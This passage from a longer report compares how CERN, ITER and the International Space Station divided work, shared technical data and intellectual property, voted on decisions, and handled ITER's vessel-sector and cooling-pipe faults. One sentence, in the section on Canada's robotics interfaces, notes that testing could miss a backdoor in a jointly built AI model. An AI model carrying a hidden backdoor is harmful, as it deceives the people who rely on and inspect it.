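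The CMS detector was also easier to divide than an accelerator or a reactor. The collaboration assembled it in large slices at the surface and lowered them into the cavern one by one, so groups could work in parallel. A muon chamber that fails leaves a gap in the data, but the others keep working.

### Shared components at ITER

ITER's members took on work according to their interests and industrial capacity. They deliberately divided some components that one country could have made alone. According to ITER, this gives every member direct industrial experience in the main fusion technologies, which it will need to build its own demonstration power plant. Governments that wanted to keep this know-how at home would not have divided the work this way.

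ITER's partners bargained for years over who would build what. Planners first divided the machine into 85 procurement packages, and Europe, Japan and Russia estimated the costs, according to slides by Sauthoff (2003), who later managed the American contribution. The American negotiators kept a table of each system's share of the total value, its likely cost to the United States, their own interest in it and the offers from all parties. The core of the machine made up 51 per cent of the value, and diagnostics and control made up 7 per cent. *Plans for US Contributions to ITER* (Sauthoff, 2007) shows that by 2007 the American contributions included all the transmission lines for two of the heating systems, seven windings for the central magnet and 8 per cent of the conductor for another set of magnets.

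That other set is the toroidal field coils, eighteen D-shaped magnets around the plasma chamber. Six members made the superconducting cable for them from niobium-tin wire. Europe wound ten coils and Japan nine, including a spare, and Japan made the steel structures that enclose them. The specification fixed the wire's diameter, the current it had to carry and how manufacturers twisted it into cable. Companies could choose between two processes for making the wire, and they sent samples of the finished conductor to a test facility in Switzerland. World output of the wire grew from about 15 tonnes a year to about 100.

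A procurement arrangement also has to specify where one member's work stops. ITER's *Procurement Arrangement 5.5.P4.US.01*, which covers diagnostic equipment from the United States, makes the United States responsible for certain cooling pipes "up to the distribution box". It also assigns the items to quality classes, with separate treatment for those that matter to nuclear safety.

Each ITER member has a *Domestic Agency*, which signs contracts with manufacturers and delivers the finished parts. India's agency has 14 procurement arrangements with ITER and has placed 50 design or fabrication contracts to carry them out, according to ITER (2025). Under the founding agreement in the Official Journal of the European Union, ITER's Director-General must ensure the "quality and fitness" of the members' parts, even though ITER's central staff usually have no contract with the manufacturers.

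ITER's vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will surround the plasma, consists of nine wedge-shaped sectors, each more than 14 metres high and weighing 440 tonnes. Europe was originally to make seven and South Korea two, but in 2016 Korea took over two of Europe's, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). The founding agreement allows such changes if the members concerned consent. Having two producers helped because Korea could take on extra sectors while Europe worked on the rest.

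Before installation, crews combine each sector of ITER's vacuum vessel with two toroidal field coils and a thermal shield, which keeps the vessel's heat away from the very cold magnets. One finished module can contain a Korean vessel sector and thermal shield, coils from Europe or Japan, conductor from several other countries, and Indian shielding blocks inside the vessel wall. A fault in any of these parts may force crews to take the whole module apart.

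### The misshapen sectors and the cracked pipes

In May 2022 crews lowered the first completed module into the assembly pit. By then ITER had found leaks in other thermal shield parts. Measurements also showed that the edges of the first three vessel sectors were the wrong shape. Noh, Rodilla Hoyo and colleagues describe both faults and the repairs in *Recovery of ITER Sector Modules from Critical Issues*.

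Those three sectors all came from Korea. The manufacturer had cut the edges of each sector's four segments before welding them together, and Noh (2025) explained at a fusion conference that nobody had compensated for the metal shrinking as it cooled. The sectors were sound, but their edges were too irregular for the automatic welding machines that were to join them, and in places there was no room for the tools.

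ITER's *Component repair* describes how engineers repaired the sectors by adding metal to low spots and machining down high ones. The worst of the three sectors needed about 400 kilograms of added metal, and the other two needed about 100 and 73. The sectors were too large to return to a factory for machining, so engineers developed portable milling machines that clamp to the steel. By the middle of 2025 they had repaired four sectors and were working on two more. Korea made only four sectors, so at least two of these six were European.

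The other fault was in the thermal shields. Manufacturers had welded cooling pipes to the panels and then coated the panels with silver to reflect heat. The process trapped chlorides near the welds, and these cracked the pipe wall, which is only about 2 millimetres thick. The cracks went through the wall and caused leaks in three places, all on parts that surround openings in the vessel. Inspectors also found shallow cracks elsewhere. Because nobody would be able to reach the pipes once the shields were in place, ITER decided to replace all 23 kilometres of them.

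Moving parts between countries then caused more damage. Some panels being shipped to a repair contractor stood in humid air at the port after a customs inspection and corroded. Noh and colleagues found that the silver was also thinner than the specification required. ITER removed the silver and polished the steel underneath, which reflects heat almost as well.

ITER had planned to correct the first module's edges in the pit, but there was too little room for the tools, and the module's thermal shield had to come out anyway. So in 2023 crews lifted the module back out and took it apart, although ITER expected this to delay the project by about three years. They began reassembling modules in September 2024 and installed the first two repaired ones in April and June 2025.

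The division between countries doesn't explain all of these problems. The errors at the edges arose within each sector, not from a mismatch between Korean and European sectors, so a single national manufacturer could have made the same mistake in all nine. Dividing the production even helped a little, because Europe delivered its sectors later and its agency says it learned from Korea's experience.

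The division did make the problems harder to manage. ITER's staff could not simply order one contractor to change its methods, because separate agencies held the contracts. The sectors were also on the project's *critical path*, so any delay to them postponed everything that followed. Crews could not install the finished magnets around the vessel and shields until they had repaired both.

### The 2024 schedule and progress since

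In June 2024 ITER's managers gave the Council a new schedule. The original date for first plasma had been 2018. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) compares the 2016 plan with the new one:

| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First operation with plasma | 2025 | 2034 |
| Deuterium–deuterium fusion | About 2035 | 2035 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Start of deuterium–tritium operation | 2035 | 2039 |

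The nine-year gap in the first row overstates the delay. The plasma planned for 2025 would have been a brief test at 100,000 amperes, less than a hundredth of the full current, in an incomplete machine. Crews would then have had to stop and install more parts. Under the new plan, they will install most of these parts first, and research will continue for 27 months from 2034. The best measure of the delay is the four-year postponement of deuterium–tritium operation, which is supposed to produce the 500 megawatts.

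The Director-General, Pietro Barabaschi, attributed the latest €5 billion cost increase to the delay, according to Physics World. Besides the repairs, ITER blamed the delay on the pandemic, the difficulty of making components for the first time and over-optimistic planning. A slide by Becoulet, a senior ITER manager, also lists problems with the nuclear regulator and late deliveries, such as that of the vacuum vessel. Under the new plan, ITER will also cool some of the finished magnets to 4 kelvin and test them before installation, to find faults while crews can still reach them.

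Assembly has gone well since then. Crews installed the sixth module in July 2026, almost six months early, and World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that they learned to work faster with each module. Europe delivered its last vessel sector that October, sixteen years after production began. It was the last large component to reach the site.

The seventh module, which followed in November, was the hardest so far because it had to fit between two others. It contains a European vessel sector, and both its neighbours contain Korean ones. The crew lowered it slightly outside its final position to leave more room, but *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that the side clearance still fell to 48 millimetres. The descent took four hours, with regular stops to let the load settle. Special tables can then adjust the module's position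 to within half a millimetre.

Once the last two modules are in place, crews must align all nine sectors and weld them into one airtight chamber. This will be the first full test of the repaired edges. The chamber will also be ITER's first nuclear safety barrier, so the welds between Korean and European steel must satisfy the French regulator.

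## What partners had to disclose and what they could withhold

Engineers cannot fit together parts from two countries unless each country describes its own. The founders of CERN, ITER and the International Space Station agreed in advance how much each partner had to disclose, but the rules differed greatly between the three projects.

### CERN's rule of publication

CERN has the simplest rule. It does no military work, and it must publish its experimental and theoretical results or otherwise make them generally available. The ban on military work makes the duty to publish acceptable, since no government would want to publish weapons research. Because everyone can read the results, no member can gain by taking them home in secret.

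CERN's disclosure rule covers what CERN discovers, but not everything its suppliers know. It also did not override export controls on equipment, such as the laser that the United States blocked from going to Serpukhov.

Publication suits CERN because it produces knowledge about particles. ITER's members hope to build and sell power plants, and the space station's partners were working with dual-use spacecraft technology, so neither group could promise to publish everything.

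### Article 19 of the space station agreement

Article 19 of the space station agreement, *Agreement among the Government of Canada, Governments of Member States* (1998), requires each partner to transfer the technical data and goods necessary for its own space agency to meet its responsibilities. There are two large exceptions. A partner can refuse a transfer it considers unnecessary, because both sides must agree on the need. No partner has to break its own laws either, so each can narrow the duty later by tightening its export controls.

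Space station agencies normally share data for "interface, integration and safety" without limiting its use. They must also share detailed design, manufacturing and processing data, and the associated software, if those purposes require it, but the sending agency can mark this material as a trade secret or as subject to export controls. It can use the mark to restrict the receiving agency and its contractors to using the data for their station work, and to forbid them to show it to anyone else without written permission.

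Partners transfer classified data only if both sides agree. The sender can first require a separate security agreement, and the recipient must protect the data at least as strictly as the sender does.

Anything sent to ESA counts as sent to all the European partner states and ESA's station contractors, unless the sender specifies otherwise. An agency that wants only a few people in Europe to see a drawing has to say so when sending it.

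The partners left exchanges between companies almost entirely to national law. They promised to encourage such exchanges and to make their "best efforts" to handle requests for permission quickly. The gap was serious because companies employed many of the engineers who needed to talk to each other.

### A request for data on a pump

Suppose ESA's engineers are connecting Columbus to the station's cooling water and ask NASA about an American pump in the same loop. They want to know the flow rate, the pressure and the shape of the connector. This is interface data, which NASA would normally send unmarked. They also ask how quickly the water would heat up if the pump stopped. This is safety data, which NASA treats the same way.

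ESA then suspects that one of the pump's bearings could shed metal into the water, and asks for a drawing of the bearing. If NASA agrees that ESA needs the drawing to judge the danger, NASA must send it, but can mark it to restrict its use. ESA may show the marked drawing to the company building Columbus's cooling system, but the company may not use it to improve the pumps it sells to satellite makers. If NASA thinks a test report would answer the question, it can offer that instead.

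Finally, ESA asks how the manufacturer hardened the bearing. ESA can use the pump safely without knowing this, so NASA can decline to answer. If the hardening process were classified, NASA could decline even if ESA needed the answer to use the pump safely.

American export law could block any of these transfers, including the one about water pressure. Article 19 would be little help if ESA's contractor called the American manufacturer directly, because the call would be an exchange between companies. The manufacturer might need its government's permission to answer the contractor's questions.

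A partner that leaves the station must continue to protect the data it received. If Canada left, it would also have to give the United States any drawings, software, spares and tooling it requested to keep Canada's robotic equipment working, because the partners called that equipment "essential". The United States would pay compensation for the equipment it took over. Russia accepted no duty to hand over such items, although the station relied on Russian modules for propulsion and life support.

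### Experiments and inventions on board

Patent law normally depends on where something happens, and orbit belongs to no country. Article 21 solves this by treating each module as part of the territory of the partner that registered it. Any of the European partner states may treat an invention made in Columbus as made in its own territory.

Article 21 also limits the use of secrecy laws. If a German astronaut invents something in the American laboratory, the United States may not use its laws on secret inventions to stop the astronaut from applying for a patent in Germany, as long as Germany can keep classified applications secret.

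These rules may have mattered less than the partners expected. In *Legal Environment for the Exploitation of the International Space Station (ISS)*, Farand (1999) assumed that researchers would usually identify an invention only after the experiment had returned to Earth, where ordinary national patent law applies. Owning a module does not entitle a partner to the data others produce in it.

Researchers could withhold much about their experiments. As Farand explained, they had to tell their space agency enough for it to check that the equipment would fit, that it was safe and that its purpose was peaceful. A drug company might have to declare that a solution was toxic, but not what it hoped to make from it. The agencies could also protect experimental data as it passed through another partner's communications network.

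### Background and generated property at ITER

ITER's founding agreement, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, has an intellectual property annex that requires members to license much of their technology to each other.

The annex distinguishes between two kinds of intellectual property. *Background intellectual property* is what a member or its contractor acquired before the agreement took effect or outside its scope. *Generated intellectual property* is what they produce in the course of ITER's work. Both can include trade secrets, as long as the owner has written them down and kept them confidential.

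Companies can keep more control over background property than over new work, so they have an incentive to describe new work as old. ITER tries to prevent this by making a company declare its background property before it wins a contract, and by allowing later changes only if ITER accepts the company's reasons (Grammatico, 2013, *Intellectual Property in the ITER Legal Framework*). The company cannot announce halfway through the work that its reports contain trade secrets.

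ITER members must also tell each other about the intellectual property they generate. A shared database lists the declarations, publications and licences, and specialists from each member have met every year since 2009 to discuss them (Takano, 2016, *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property*). An Intellectual Property Board monitors the database (ITER Organization, *Intellectual property*).

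The owner's duties depend on the kind of property and on what the other members want to do with it:

| Property | Public fusion research | Commercial fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | Free, irrevocable licence | Licence on terms no worse than other customers get |
| Background, not secret, and needed for ITER | Free, irrevocable licence | Best efforts to sell the component or license the technology |
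| Background trade secrets needed for ITER | Free use by ITER itself; best efforts to sell other members a licence or the finished item | Best efforts to sell the component or license the technology |

For uses outside fusion, the annex only encourages members to share.

Suppose a Japanese company with a secret way of heat-treating superconducting wire wins an ITER contract. During the work, it invents a better joint between cables. The company may own the rights to both. A Chinese public laboratory can use the new joint free of charge in its fusion research. China can also obtain a licence to use it in commercial fusion and pass the licence on to Chinese companies, on terms no worse than the Japanese company gives anyone else.

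The heat treatment is much better protected. ITER can use the confidential information it needs to operate and repair the magnets, but it must keep that information secret and pay for any damage caused by misuse. If China wants the treatment for its own research, the Japanese side must make its best efforts either to license it or to sell the finished wire. The Japanese side can therefore supply China with wire for years without explaining how to make it.

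These licences continue after a member withdraws. A state that regretted sharing its technology could not end the other members' right to use it by leaving ITER, and they could not punish a departing state by cancelling its licences. Members must also agree unanimously on the rules for licensing ITER's generated intellectual property to organisations in non-member countries, so any member can block rules it considers too loose.

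Like CERN, ITER must publish its scientific results, but it may first wait a "reasonable period" so that inventors can protect their work.

### Peaceful uses of ITER's technology

Four ITER members, China, India, Russia and the United States, have nuclear weapons, as does France, which takes part through Euratom. Tritium, one of ITER's fuels, also increases the power of nuclear warheads. Under Article 20 of ITER's founding agreement, members may use the material, equipment and technology they receive or generate through the project only for peaceful purposes, and may not pass any of it to others for nuclear weapons or other non-peaceful uses. France will still have to follow these rules when it takes over the site to dismantle the reactor.

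Members may still use technology for their own purposes, including military ones, if they acquired it independently. This makes the promise hard to check, because a weapons laboratory could learn a technique for handling tritium from ITER and claim to have developed it alone. Members must take "appropriate measures" and consult each other, but Article 20 gives nobody the right to inspect a national laboratory.

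National export controls probably offer more protection, because a government can apply them before the technology leaves the country. ITER's members and the station's partners do not have to transfer anything if doing so would break their own laws.

### American export controls on the station

The exception for national law caused years of trouble on the space station. The United States applied its International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control exports of military goods and related technical data, to key parts of the civilian station. Because a conversation could count as an export, American contractors needed a technical assistance agreement with their foreign counterparts before they could discuss the controlled technology.

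NASA had promised to give its partners the technology and data they needed, but members of Congress doubted that it was protecting this material well enough. In response, GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reviewed NASA's export licences, its plans to export encryption technology and assessments of its controls.

Jacobs and See (2004) gave the view from NASA's Johnson Space Center in *Lessons Learned and Recommendations on International Participation from the International Space Station*. NASA had believed it understood the export rules when the programme began, but it kept running into obstacles it had not expected. Contractors were repeatedly unable to discuss technical matters because they had no assistance agreement with the other side. Japan's space agency eventually accepted such agreements, but ESA did not, and Jacobs and See blamed this for "numerous delays and inefficiencies" in passing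 on information.

The partners who objected thought the extra agreements were redundant, and they had some reason to, because their governments had already promised to protect marked data. But those governments had left exchanges between companies to national law, so the United States did not break the station agreement by asking for more.

The dispute became urgent as ESA prepared to launch its first Automated Transfer Vehicle, an uncrewed cargo craft that would dock itself with the occupied station. Control centres in France, Russia and the United States had to work together on the flight. A task force that Congress had ordered to examine the station's safety warned that contractors, who made up most of the operations workforce, could not talk freely to their foreign colleagues. The *Final Report of the International Space Station Independent Safety Task Force* (SpaceRef, 2007) called the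 restrictions "a threat to the safe and successful integration and operation of the Station" and urged the State Department to exempt NASA's contractors by that summer so that training could go ahead.

Besides export controls, the task force's worries about the flight included the new control centre in Toulouse, differences of language and culture, and the lack of a test flight, according to SpaceNews. A Boeing manager had questioned whether the technology was worth protecting, saying the year before that it was 20 years old and that ITAR was "irrelevant", FlightGlobal reported. Boeing stood to gain from looser rules, but many of the station's designs were old by then.

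The cargo craft docked safely in April 2008, but a year later ESA still complained that ITAR had slowed "crucial collaboration" between American and European contractors and caused many difficulties in preparing and launching it. The complaint appears in the ISS Multilateral Coordination Board's *International Space Station Lessons Learned as Applied to Exploration* (2009), to which all five partners contributed. Three of the report's 56 lessons concern export controls and the transfer of technical information.

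Canada reported "a very significant difficulty for all of the partners" in getting controlled data from NASA's contractors, and suggested that governments restrict specific items instead of broad categories. Japan bought hardware abroad without getting enough technical information about it, which delayed its work and raised its costs. NASA left export controls out of its own list of lessons, although it signed the joint list.

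The joint summary exaggerated at least one complaint. Japan had written of "a few obstacles" in transferring information about common interfaces, and the summary changed this to "numerous obstacles". None of the partners who complained estimated how much delay or expense the controls had caused, or said what they had protected. Agencies on three continents described the same problem, which is strong evidence that the controls slowed the work, but the size of the delay is unclear.

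American law was one of several obstacles. Jacobs and See found that some partners accepted the station's rules on trade secrets but failed to write them into their contractors' terms. In other cases, national laws that NASA had not known about appeared to contradict what the partners had agreed.

### Using a part without knowing how to make it

Rivals could keep many of their secrets because their partners could use a part safely without knowing how to make it. The space station's partners therefore restricted interface and safety data less than manufacturing data, and ITER's members let a company sell a finished component instead of licensing its trade secrets. In both projects, limits on the use of shared data still applied after a partner left, so a government could disclose a design without losing all legal protection if relations broke down.

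The legal protection had weaknesses. Engineers could still remember a drawing after seeing it, even if it was marked, and Jacobs and See described the enforcement of data exchange agreements as "non-existent". It was safer to need less data, and they advised NASA to keep technical interfaces to a minimum. They also advised it to exclude a component from a partnership if export controls might later prevent NASA from checking it.

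They also suggested that partners trade services instead of equipment, such as oxygen instead of a plant to produce it. They reasoned that a partner takes better care of equipment it will continue to own. A partner that supplies only oxygen also has less need to explain how the plant works.

Users of a sealed component still need evidence that it is safe and will fit. American and Soviet engineers had tested much of the Apollo–Soyuz hardware together. But the station's partners made very few direct fit checks on the ground before joining their parts in orbit, according to Aerospace America's *Lessons for exploration from the International Space Station*. They had to rely more on each other's measurements and test records. NASA often wanted more testing than its partners would pay for, and they argued about whether a partner's own tests were as good as NASA's.

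Canada's robots had to handle equipment from other partners, and its engineers found that some replacement units and robotic tools did not match the agreed interfaces. Canada asked to see the records showing that each item met its interface requirements, and to attend the design and test reviews, early enough for the builder to correct mistakes cheaply. It did not ask for the manufacturing methods. This access would have been enough for a robotic tool, because tests can show whether it fits and works, but it would not be enough for a jointly built AI model, because tests could miss a backdoor.

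## Who decides in each project

Partners who have agreed on interfaces and data can still disagree about money, schedules or design. CERN's members settle such disagreements by majority vote, while ITER's members need unanimity for their most important decisions. On the space station, NASA can decide when the partners fail to agree, but a partner can refuse to apply the decision to its own modules.

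### One vote each at CERN

Each of CERN's 25 member states may send two delegates to the Council but has only one vote. Decisions need a simple majority of the members voting, unless CERN's convention requires more. To approve a new programme or change an existing one, the Council needs two-thirds of all the members, which is now 17 votes. Nine members can therefore block a programme, even by abstaining. The annual budget needs two-thirds of the members who vote, so abstentions don't count against it.

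Every three years, CERN's Council updates each member's share of the costs based on its average income over the latest three years with available statistics. The Council can reduce a poorer member's payments and cap any one member's share of a programme's cost. Each member has one vote regardless of how much it pays, so Germany, the United Kingdom and France provide nearly half of the budget but have three of the 25 votes. A member that falls far enough behind with its payments loses its vote.

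The Council can also decide by consensus, which its rules of procedure define as general support with no vote and no objection from any member (CERN, 2023). It uses consensus to admit associate members, for example.

### Unanimity and weighted votes at ITER

ITER's Council normally meets twice a year. Article 6 of the founding agreement, in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires unanimity for many decisions that CERN's members can take by a two-thirds majority:

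| Decision | CERN | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Admit a new member | All members | All members |
| Appoint the Director-General | Two-thirds of all members | All members |
| Change how members share the costs | Two-thirds of all members | All members |
| Approve a new programme (CERN) or the total budget (ITER) | Two-thirds of all members | All members |
| Adopt the annual budget | Two-thirds of members voting | Weighted vote, if there is no consensus |

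ITER's members need unanimity to change the main management structure or the voting system. On most other matters they must try to reach consensus, and if they fail, they vote. The agreement requires only that the votes reflect the members' contributions. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) gives the voting weights.

During ITER's construction, Europe has three votes and each of the other six members has one. A decision needs six of these nine votes. Europe pays almost half the cost but cannot pass a decision alone, and the other six can outvote it if they all agree. Europe and any one other member can block a decision, as can any four of the others. When the reactor is operating, Europe will have six votes, Japan and the United States three each, and China, India, South Korea and Russia two each. A decision will then need 11 of the 20 votes, from at least four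 members.

Decisions about safety and licensing also need Europe's agreement, because the reactor is on its territory.

The Director-General and staff of both ITER and CERN may not take instructions from any government. But ITER must divide its posts among its members roughly in proportion to their contributions, a requirement that later caused trouble.

### The American lead on the space station

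Article 7 of the *Agreement concerning cooperation on the Civil International Space Station* (1998) sets consensus as "the goal", but the American lead role makes NASA responsible for fitting the whole station together and planning its operation. Under the agreement, NASA's memoranda with the other agencies determine what happens when the partners can't reach consensus.

The memoranda set up a control board for design and assembly, chaired by NASA. Under the *ESA/NASA ISS Memorandum of Understanding*, the chair must make every effort to reach consensus but can decide without it. ESA can appeal to a committee whose two co-chairs, one from each agency, must decide together. Until they do, ESA need not apply the chair's decision to its own modules, although NASA may apply it to NASA's. The 1998 *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* between NASA and the Russian Space Agency gives the Russian agency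 the same right.

All five agencies sit on a separate board, also chaired by NASA, that covers the station's operation and use. If they can't agree in the time available, the chair can decide. A partner that disagrees can ask for formal consultations and, in the meantime, delay carrying out the decision on its own modules.

The chair has no such power over political questions. If ESA wanted to let a Chinese institute use Columbus and Russia objected, NASA could not overrule Russia, even if NASA supported the idea.

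NASA's position is stronger than these rules suggest, because each of the other agencies has a memorandum only with NASA. Ferrazzani and Farand compare this to a wheel with NASA as the hub. NASA must also be a party to every detailed arrangement that carries out the memoranda, so the other partners cannot make one without it.

### A costly change of design

Suppose tests cast doubt on an important component, and engineers propose a new design that would cost 300 million francs, euros or dollars. One major partner thinks the old design is good enough.

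Suppose Germany opposes the redesign of a magnet for a new accelerator at CERN. If the redesign changes the programme as the Council defined it, it needs 17 votes. Germany has one vote, so to block the redesign it must persuade eight other members to vote against it or abstain. If Germany fails, it has to pay its normal share, about 61 million francs.

Germany could delay the decision, but not for long. Every member sits on CERN's Finance Committee. If the committee refuses to recommend a proposal that needs its support, the Council discusses the proposal and sends it back to the committee. After a second refusal, the Council may vote anyway. The Council usually meets four times a year, so a decision on a contested redesign would probably take three to six months.

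At ITER, Japan's power to block the redesign of a component it supplies depends on the budget. If the redesign would push the project beyond its total budget and the permitted margin, Japan can block it alone, indefinitely. If the money is already available, Japan has only one vote in nine and needs three more to block the change. Europe's support would be enough. The Council could not give the work to another member without Japan's consent.

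Even if the Council outvoted Japan, the Japanese agency would still hold the contract with the manufacturer and would have to negotiate the changes. It would probably also argue with ITER's staff about who should pay for them. Other members might have to alter neighbouring parts. According to *Pull together for fusion*, such exchanges between ITER, its members and their suppliers had already cost tens of millions of euros.

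The French nuclear regulator is the only body that could effectively force a change on ITER, because ITER must obey French safety law and its Council cannot vote to exempt it. Without an order from the regulator, a decision could easily take six months, the usual time between Council meetings, unless a member or the Director-General asked for an extra session.

If NASA wanted Russia to add shielding to a Russian module on the space station, NASA's chair could decide within weeks, but Russia could appeal and leave the module unchanged. NASA could not outvote Russia on appeal because the appeal committee's co-chairs must agree. NASA faced much the same problem in 1999 with the Russian Service Module, and planned to waive the debris requirement for its launch.

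On the International Space Station, NASA would have had more power over Europe than over Russia, which had its own rockets. The shuttle was to carry Europe's Columbus laboratory into orbit, and NASA's memorandum with ESA required NASA to certify that anything launched on the shuttle was acceptable.

### Cadarache or Rokkasho

ITER's members had to agree on a site before they could sign a founding agreement. ITER's *28 June 2005* (2015) traces the contest to host the project to April 2001, when a group of Canadian industrialists and academics offered a site at Clarington, near Toronto. Japan offered Rokkasho, in the north of its main island, which already had a uranium enrichment plant and other nuclear facilities. France proposed Cadarache, its large nuclear research centre north of Marseille, and Spain proposed Vandellòs, on the coast south of Tarragona.

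In November 2003 the EU's research ministers unanimously chose Cadarache as Europe's candidate site for ITER, and Spain received the headquarters of the agency that would deliver Europe's parts. The Canadian group withdrew the next month.

Ministers from the six remaining ITER parties met in Reston, Virginia, in December 2003 to choose a site. China and Russia supported Cadarache, while South Korea and the United States supported Rokkasho. The Americans preferred Rokkasho because it was closer to a port, according to The Vindicator's *Site in southern France chosen for $13B nuclear fusion reactor*. The Europeans argued that the staff and facilities at Cadarache would reduce the risks. The ministers announced that they had "two excellent sites" but did not choose between them.

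No party could break the tie. Even under the weighted voting the members adopted later, Europe, China and Russia would have had five votes, one fewer than they needed.

The deadlock lasted another 18 months. The parties met in Vienna in February and June 2004, and politicians on both sides joined the argument. At times Europe seemed ready to build the reactor without Japan's supporters, according to Times Higher Education's *Lengthy ITER dispute concludes in favour of France* (2005).

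Japan and the European Union eventually made progress on ITER's site by negotiating what the loser would get. Japan submitted a proposal on this in September 2004, and the Europeans replied in November with the idea of a "privileged partnership". Their *Joint Paper* (2005), which contains the final terms, refers only to "the Host" and "the non-Host". This probably made the bargaining easier, because neither side had to concede the site before discussing compensation.

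The host would pay half the construction cost and prepare the site. The other five parties would pay 10 per cent each, but the non-host would receive much more than the others for its money:

- Its industry would make 20 per cent of the components, half of them at the host's expense.
- It would provide 20 per cent of the staff, and the host would support its candidate for Director-General.
- A significant number of Council meetings and some other headquarters functions would take place on its territory.
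- The two sides would each contribute €339 million to other fusion projects there, such as a computing centre or a smaller tokamak.
- If the parties later built a demonstration power plant together, the host would support the non-host's bid for the site.

ITER's host also promised to accept a voting system it could not dominate, which is why Europe has only a third of the votes during construction.

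On 28 June 2005, ministers meeting in Moscow unanimously chose Cadarache, France, as ITER's site. Yasuo Shimomura, who led ITER's international team, said that Japan gave up its bid to host the reactor because further delay would harm both ITER and fusion research generally (Physics Today's *Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan* (2005)).

The ITER bargain was good for Japan, which would make twice as many components as its contribution paid for, while Europe would spend hundreds of millions of euros on Japanese research. But the bargain also settled that ITER's first Director-General would be Japanese before anyone had compared the candidates. The partners later extended this privilege, so the second Director-General was Japanese too.

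### The 2013 management assessment

The founding agreement requires the Council to appoint an outside assessor every two years to examine ITER's management. The third assessment, in 2013, was by far the most damaging. William Madia, who had directed two large American national laboratories, led the team. In a summary leaked to The New Yorker, the team warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control".

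The assessors criticised ITER's leaders as weak and too slow to act, and said the project had no realistic schedule. According to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014), the official completion date was still 2019, but people inside and outside the project expected it to be finished in about 2023.

ITER's central staff and the members' Domestic Agencies worked largely independently, although neither could succeed without the other. Some agencies used their delegates to the Council to pressure ITER's managers instead of dealing with the managers directly. Robert Iotti, the Council's American chair, told Science (2014) that this antagonism was one of ITER's biggest problems.

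The assessors also found that politics often influenced the Council's votes and that it acted only when unanimous, with a devastating effect on cost and schedule. The agreement let the members settle many questions with six votes out of nine, but they were not using that power. They may have been reluctant to outvote a partner whose parts they needed.

ITER had too many senior managers, partly because their nationalities had to match the members' contributions. "Inefficiencies were built in with the full consent of the parties," Iotti said. Osamu Motojima, the Director-General, complained that he could not always appoint the best person regardless of nationality. Iotti replied that Motojima had that power but had not always been willing to resist political pressure.

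The team made 11 recommendations. It wanted a new Director-General sooner than planned and fewer senior managers. It also asked for better systems engineering, a stronger nuclear safety culture, a realistic schedule and less bureaucracy, according to Fusion Power Associates, an American group that promotes fusion research.

The Council received the assessment in November 2013. At an extra session the following February, it unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation, including changes to its own working methods, as ITER (2014) announced. An Indian team had raised many of the same problems in 2011. Iotti said the difference this time was the Council's attitude, but the members also had a new reason to hurry, because Dianne Feinstein, the senator in charge of the relevant budget, was threatening to remove the entire American contribution of $150 million for 2015.

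The ITER Council took another year to replace the project's leader. In March 2015 it appointed Bernard Bigot, who had run the French atomic energy commission, and endorsed an action plan, according to Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*. Bigot set up an Executive Project Board to make the central staff and the Domestic Agencies work together. Physics Today's *New ITER head is confident the fusion energy project will succeed* explained that he could also choose his senior managers, except for two deputies who needed the Council's approval.

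Bigot wanted faster decisions because each day of waiting for a design or procurement decision cost more than $1 million, according to E&E News' *Under new leadership, the long hunt for emission-free fusion energy rumbles on*. At that rate, waiting six months for the next ordinary Council meeting would cost over $180 million.

The effect of the reforms is hard to judge. ITER adopted a new schedule in 2016 and missed that one too, but the misshapen vessel sectors and cracked pipes were manufacturing faults, which a better-run Council might not have prevented. The reforms also left the members' vetoes in place, since changing them would have required another agreement.

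### A lead partner or equal partners

The best argument for a lead partner is that it can decide when the others disagree. The space station needed one because its modules had to share power, air and crews from the beginning. ESA and NASA argued for a long time about export controls, so Ferrazzani and Farand are too generous when they credit the station's legal arrangements with "orderly decision-making" and claim there was never "a trace of dispute". But the partners did assemble the station, and none of their disagreements stopped the work for 18 months as the site contest did at ITER.

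The station fell behind schedule despite quicker decisions. NASA and ESA's memorandum set October 2002 as the target for launching Columbus, but it launched in February 2008. One important cause was the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, which delayed the station and raised every partner's costs for almost three years, according to Ferrazzani and Farand. The other partners had to wait because NASA, the lead partner, carried so much of their hardware on its shuttles.

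A lead partner can also shape a joint project as if it were its own. Ferrazzani and Farand acknowledge that leading the space station allowed the United States to impose specifications on its partners, along with the costs of meeting them. Allies might tolerate this, but a rival has more reason to fear it. Russia badly needed money when it accepted the American lead, but still kept its own rockets, its control centre in Moscow and the right to leave its modules unchanged.

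CERN is the best evidence that equal partners can avoid deadlock. No state leads it, yet a majority can start an expensive programme against the wishes of CERN's largest contributor. However, an outvoted government loses some money and perhaps some influence over physics. It does not have to worry that the majority will use the accelerator against it. Most of CERN's members are also allies.

ITER's members include several rivals, and they insisted on vetoes over the budget, the leadership and the division of costs. The vetoes slowed the project, but they may also help explain why all seven are still members. A government can defend a difficult project at home more easily if nobody can force it to accept a larger total budget.

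Equal partners can get some of the benefits of leadership by giving more power to a director instead of to one state. CERN's members do this, and ITER's members moved that way when they let Bigot choose most of his managers. It works only if the members can agree on a director and then not interfere. ITER's members must choose the director unanimously, and for the first ten years the choice was tied to the bargain over the site.

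CERN's voting system would not work for a joint project between only two rivals, because each would have one vote and neither could outvote the other. They would have to accept deadlock on some questions, let one of them lead, or give the deciding vote to other states or to a director they both chose.

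## Late deliveries, sanctions and war

Voting rules are of little use when a partner accepts a task and then cannot pay for it. This happened on the space station in the 1990s, when Russia fell behind on a module that every other partner needed. All three projects also had to decide how to treat Russia after it annexed Crimea in 2014 and began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

### The Russian Service Module

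The Service Module, which Russia named Zvezda, was the first major part of the station that Russia had to pay for with its own money. It contained the first living quarters and the life support, flight controls and engines for the early station. No crew could live on board permanently until it arrived, so any delay to the module would delay the whole project.

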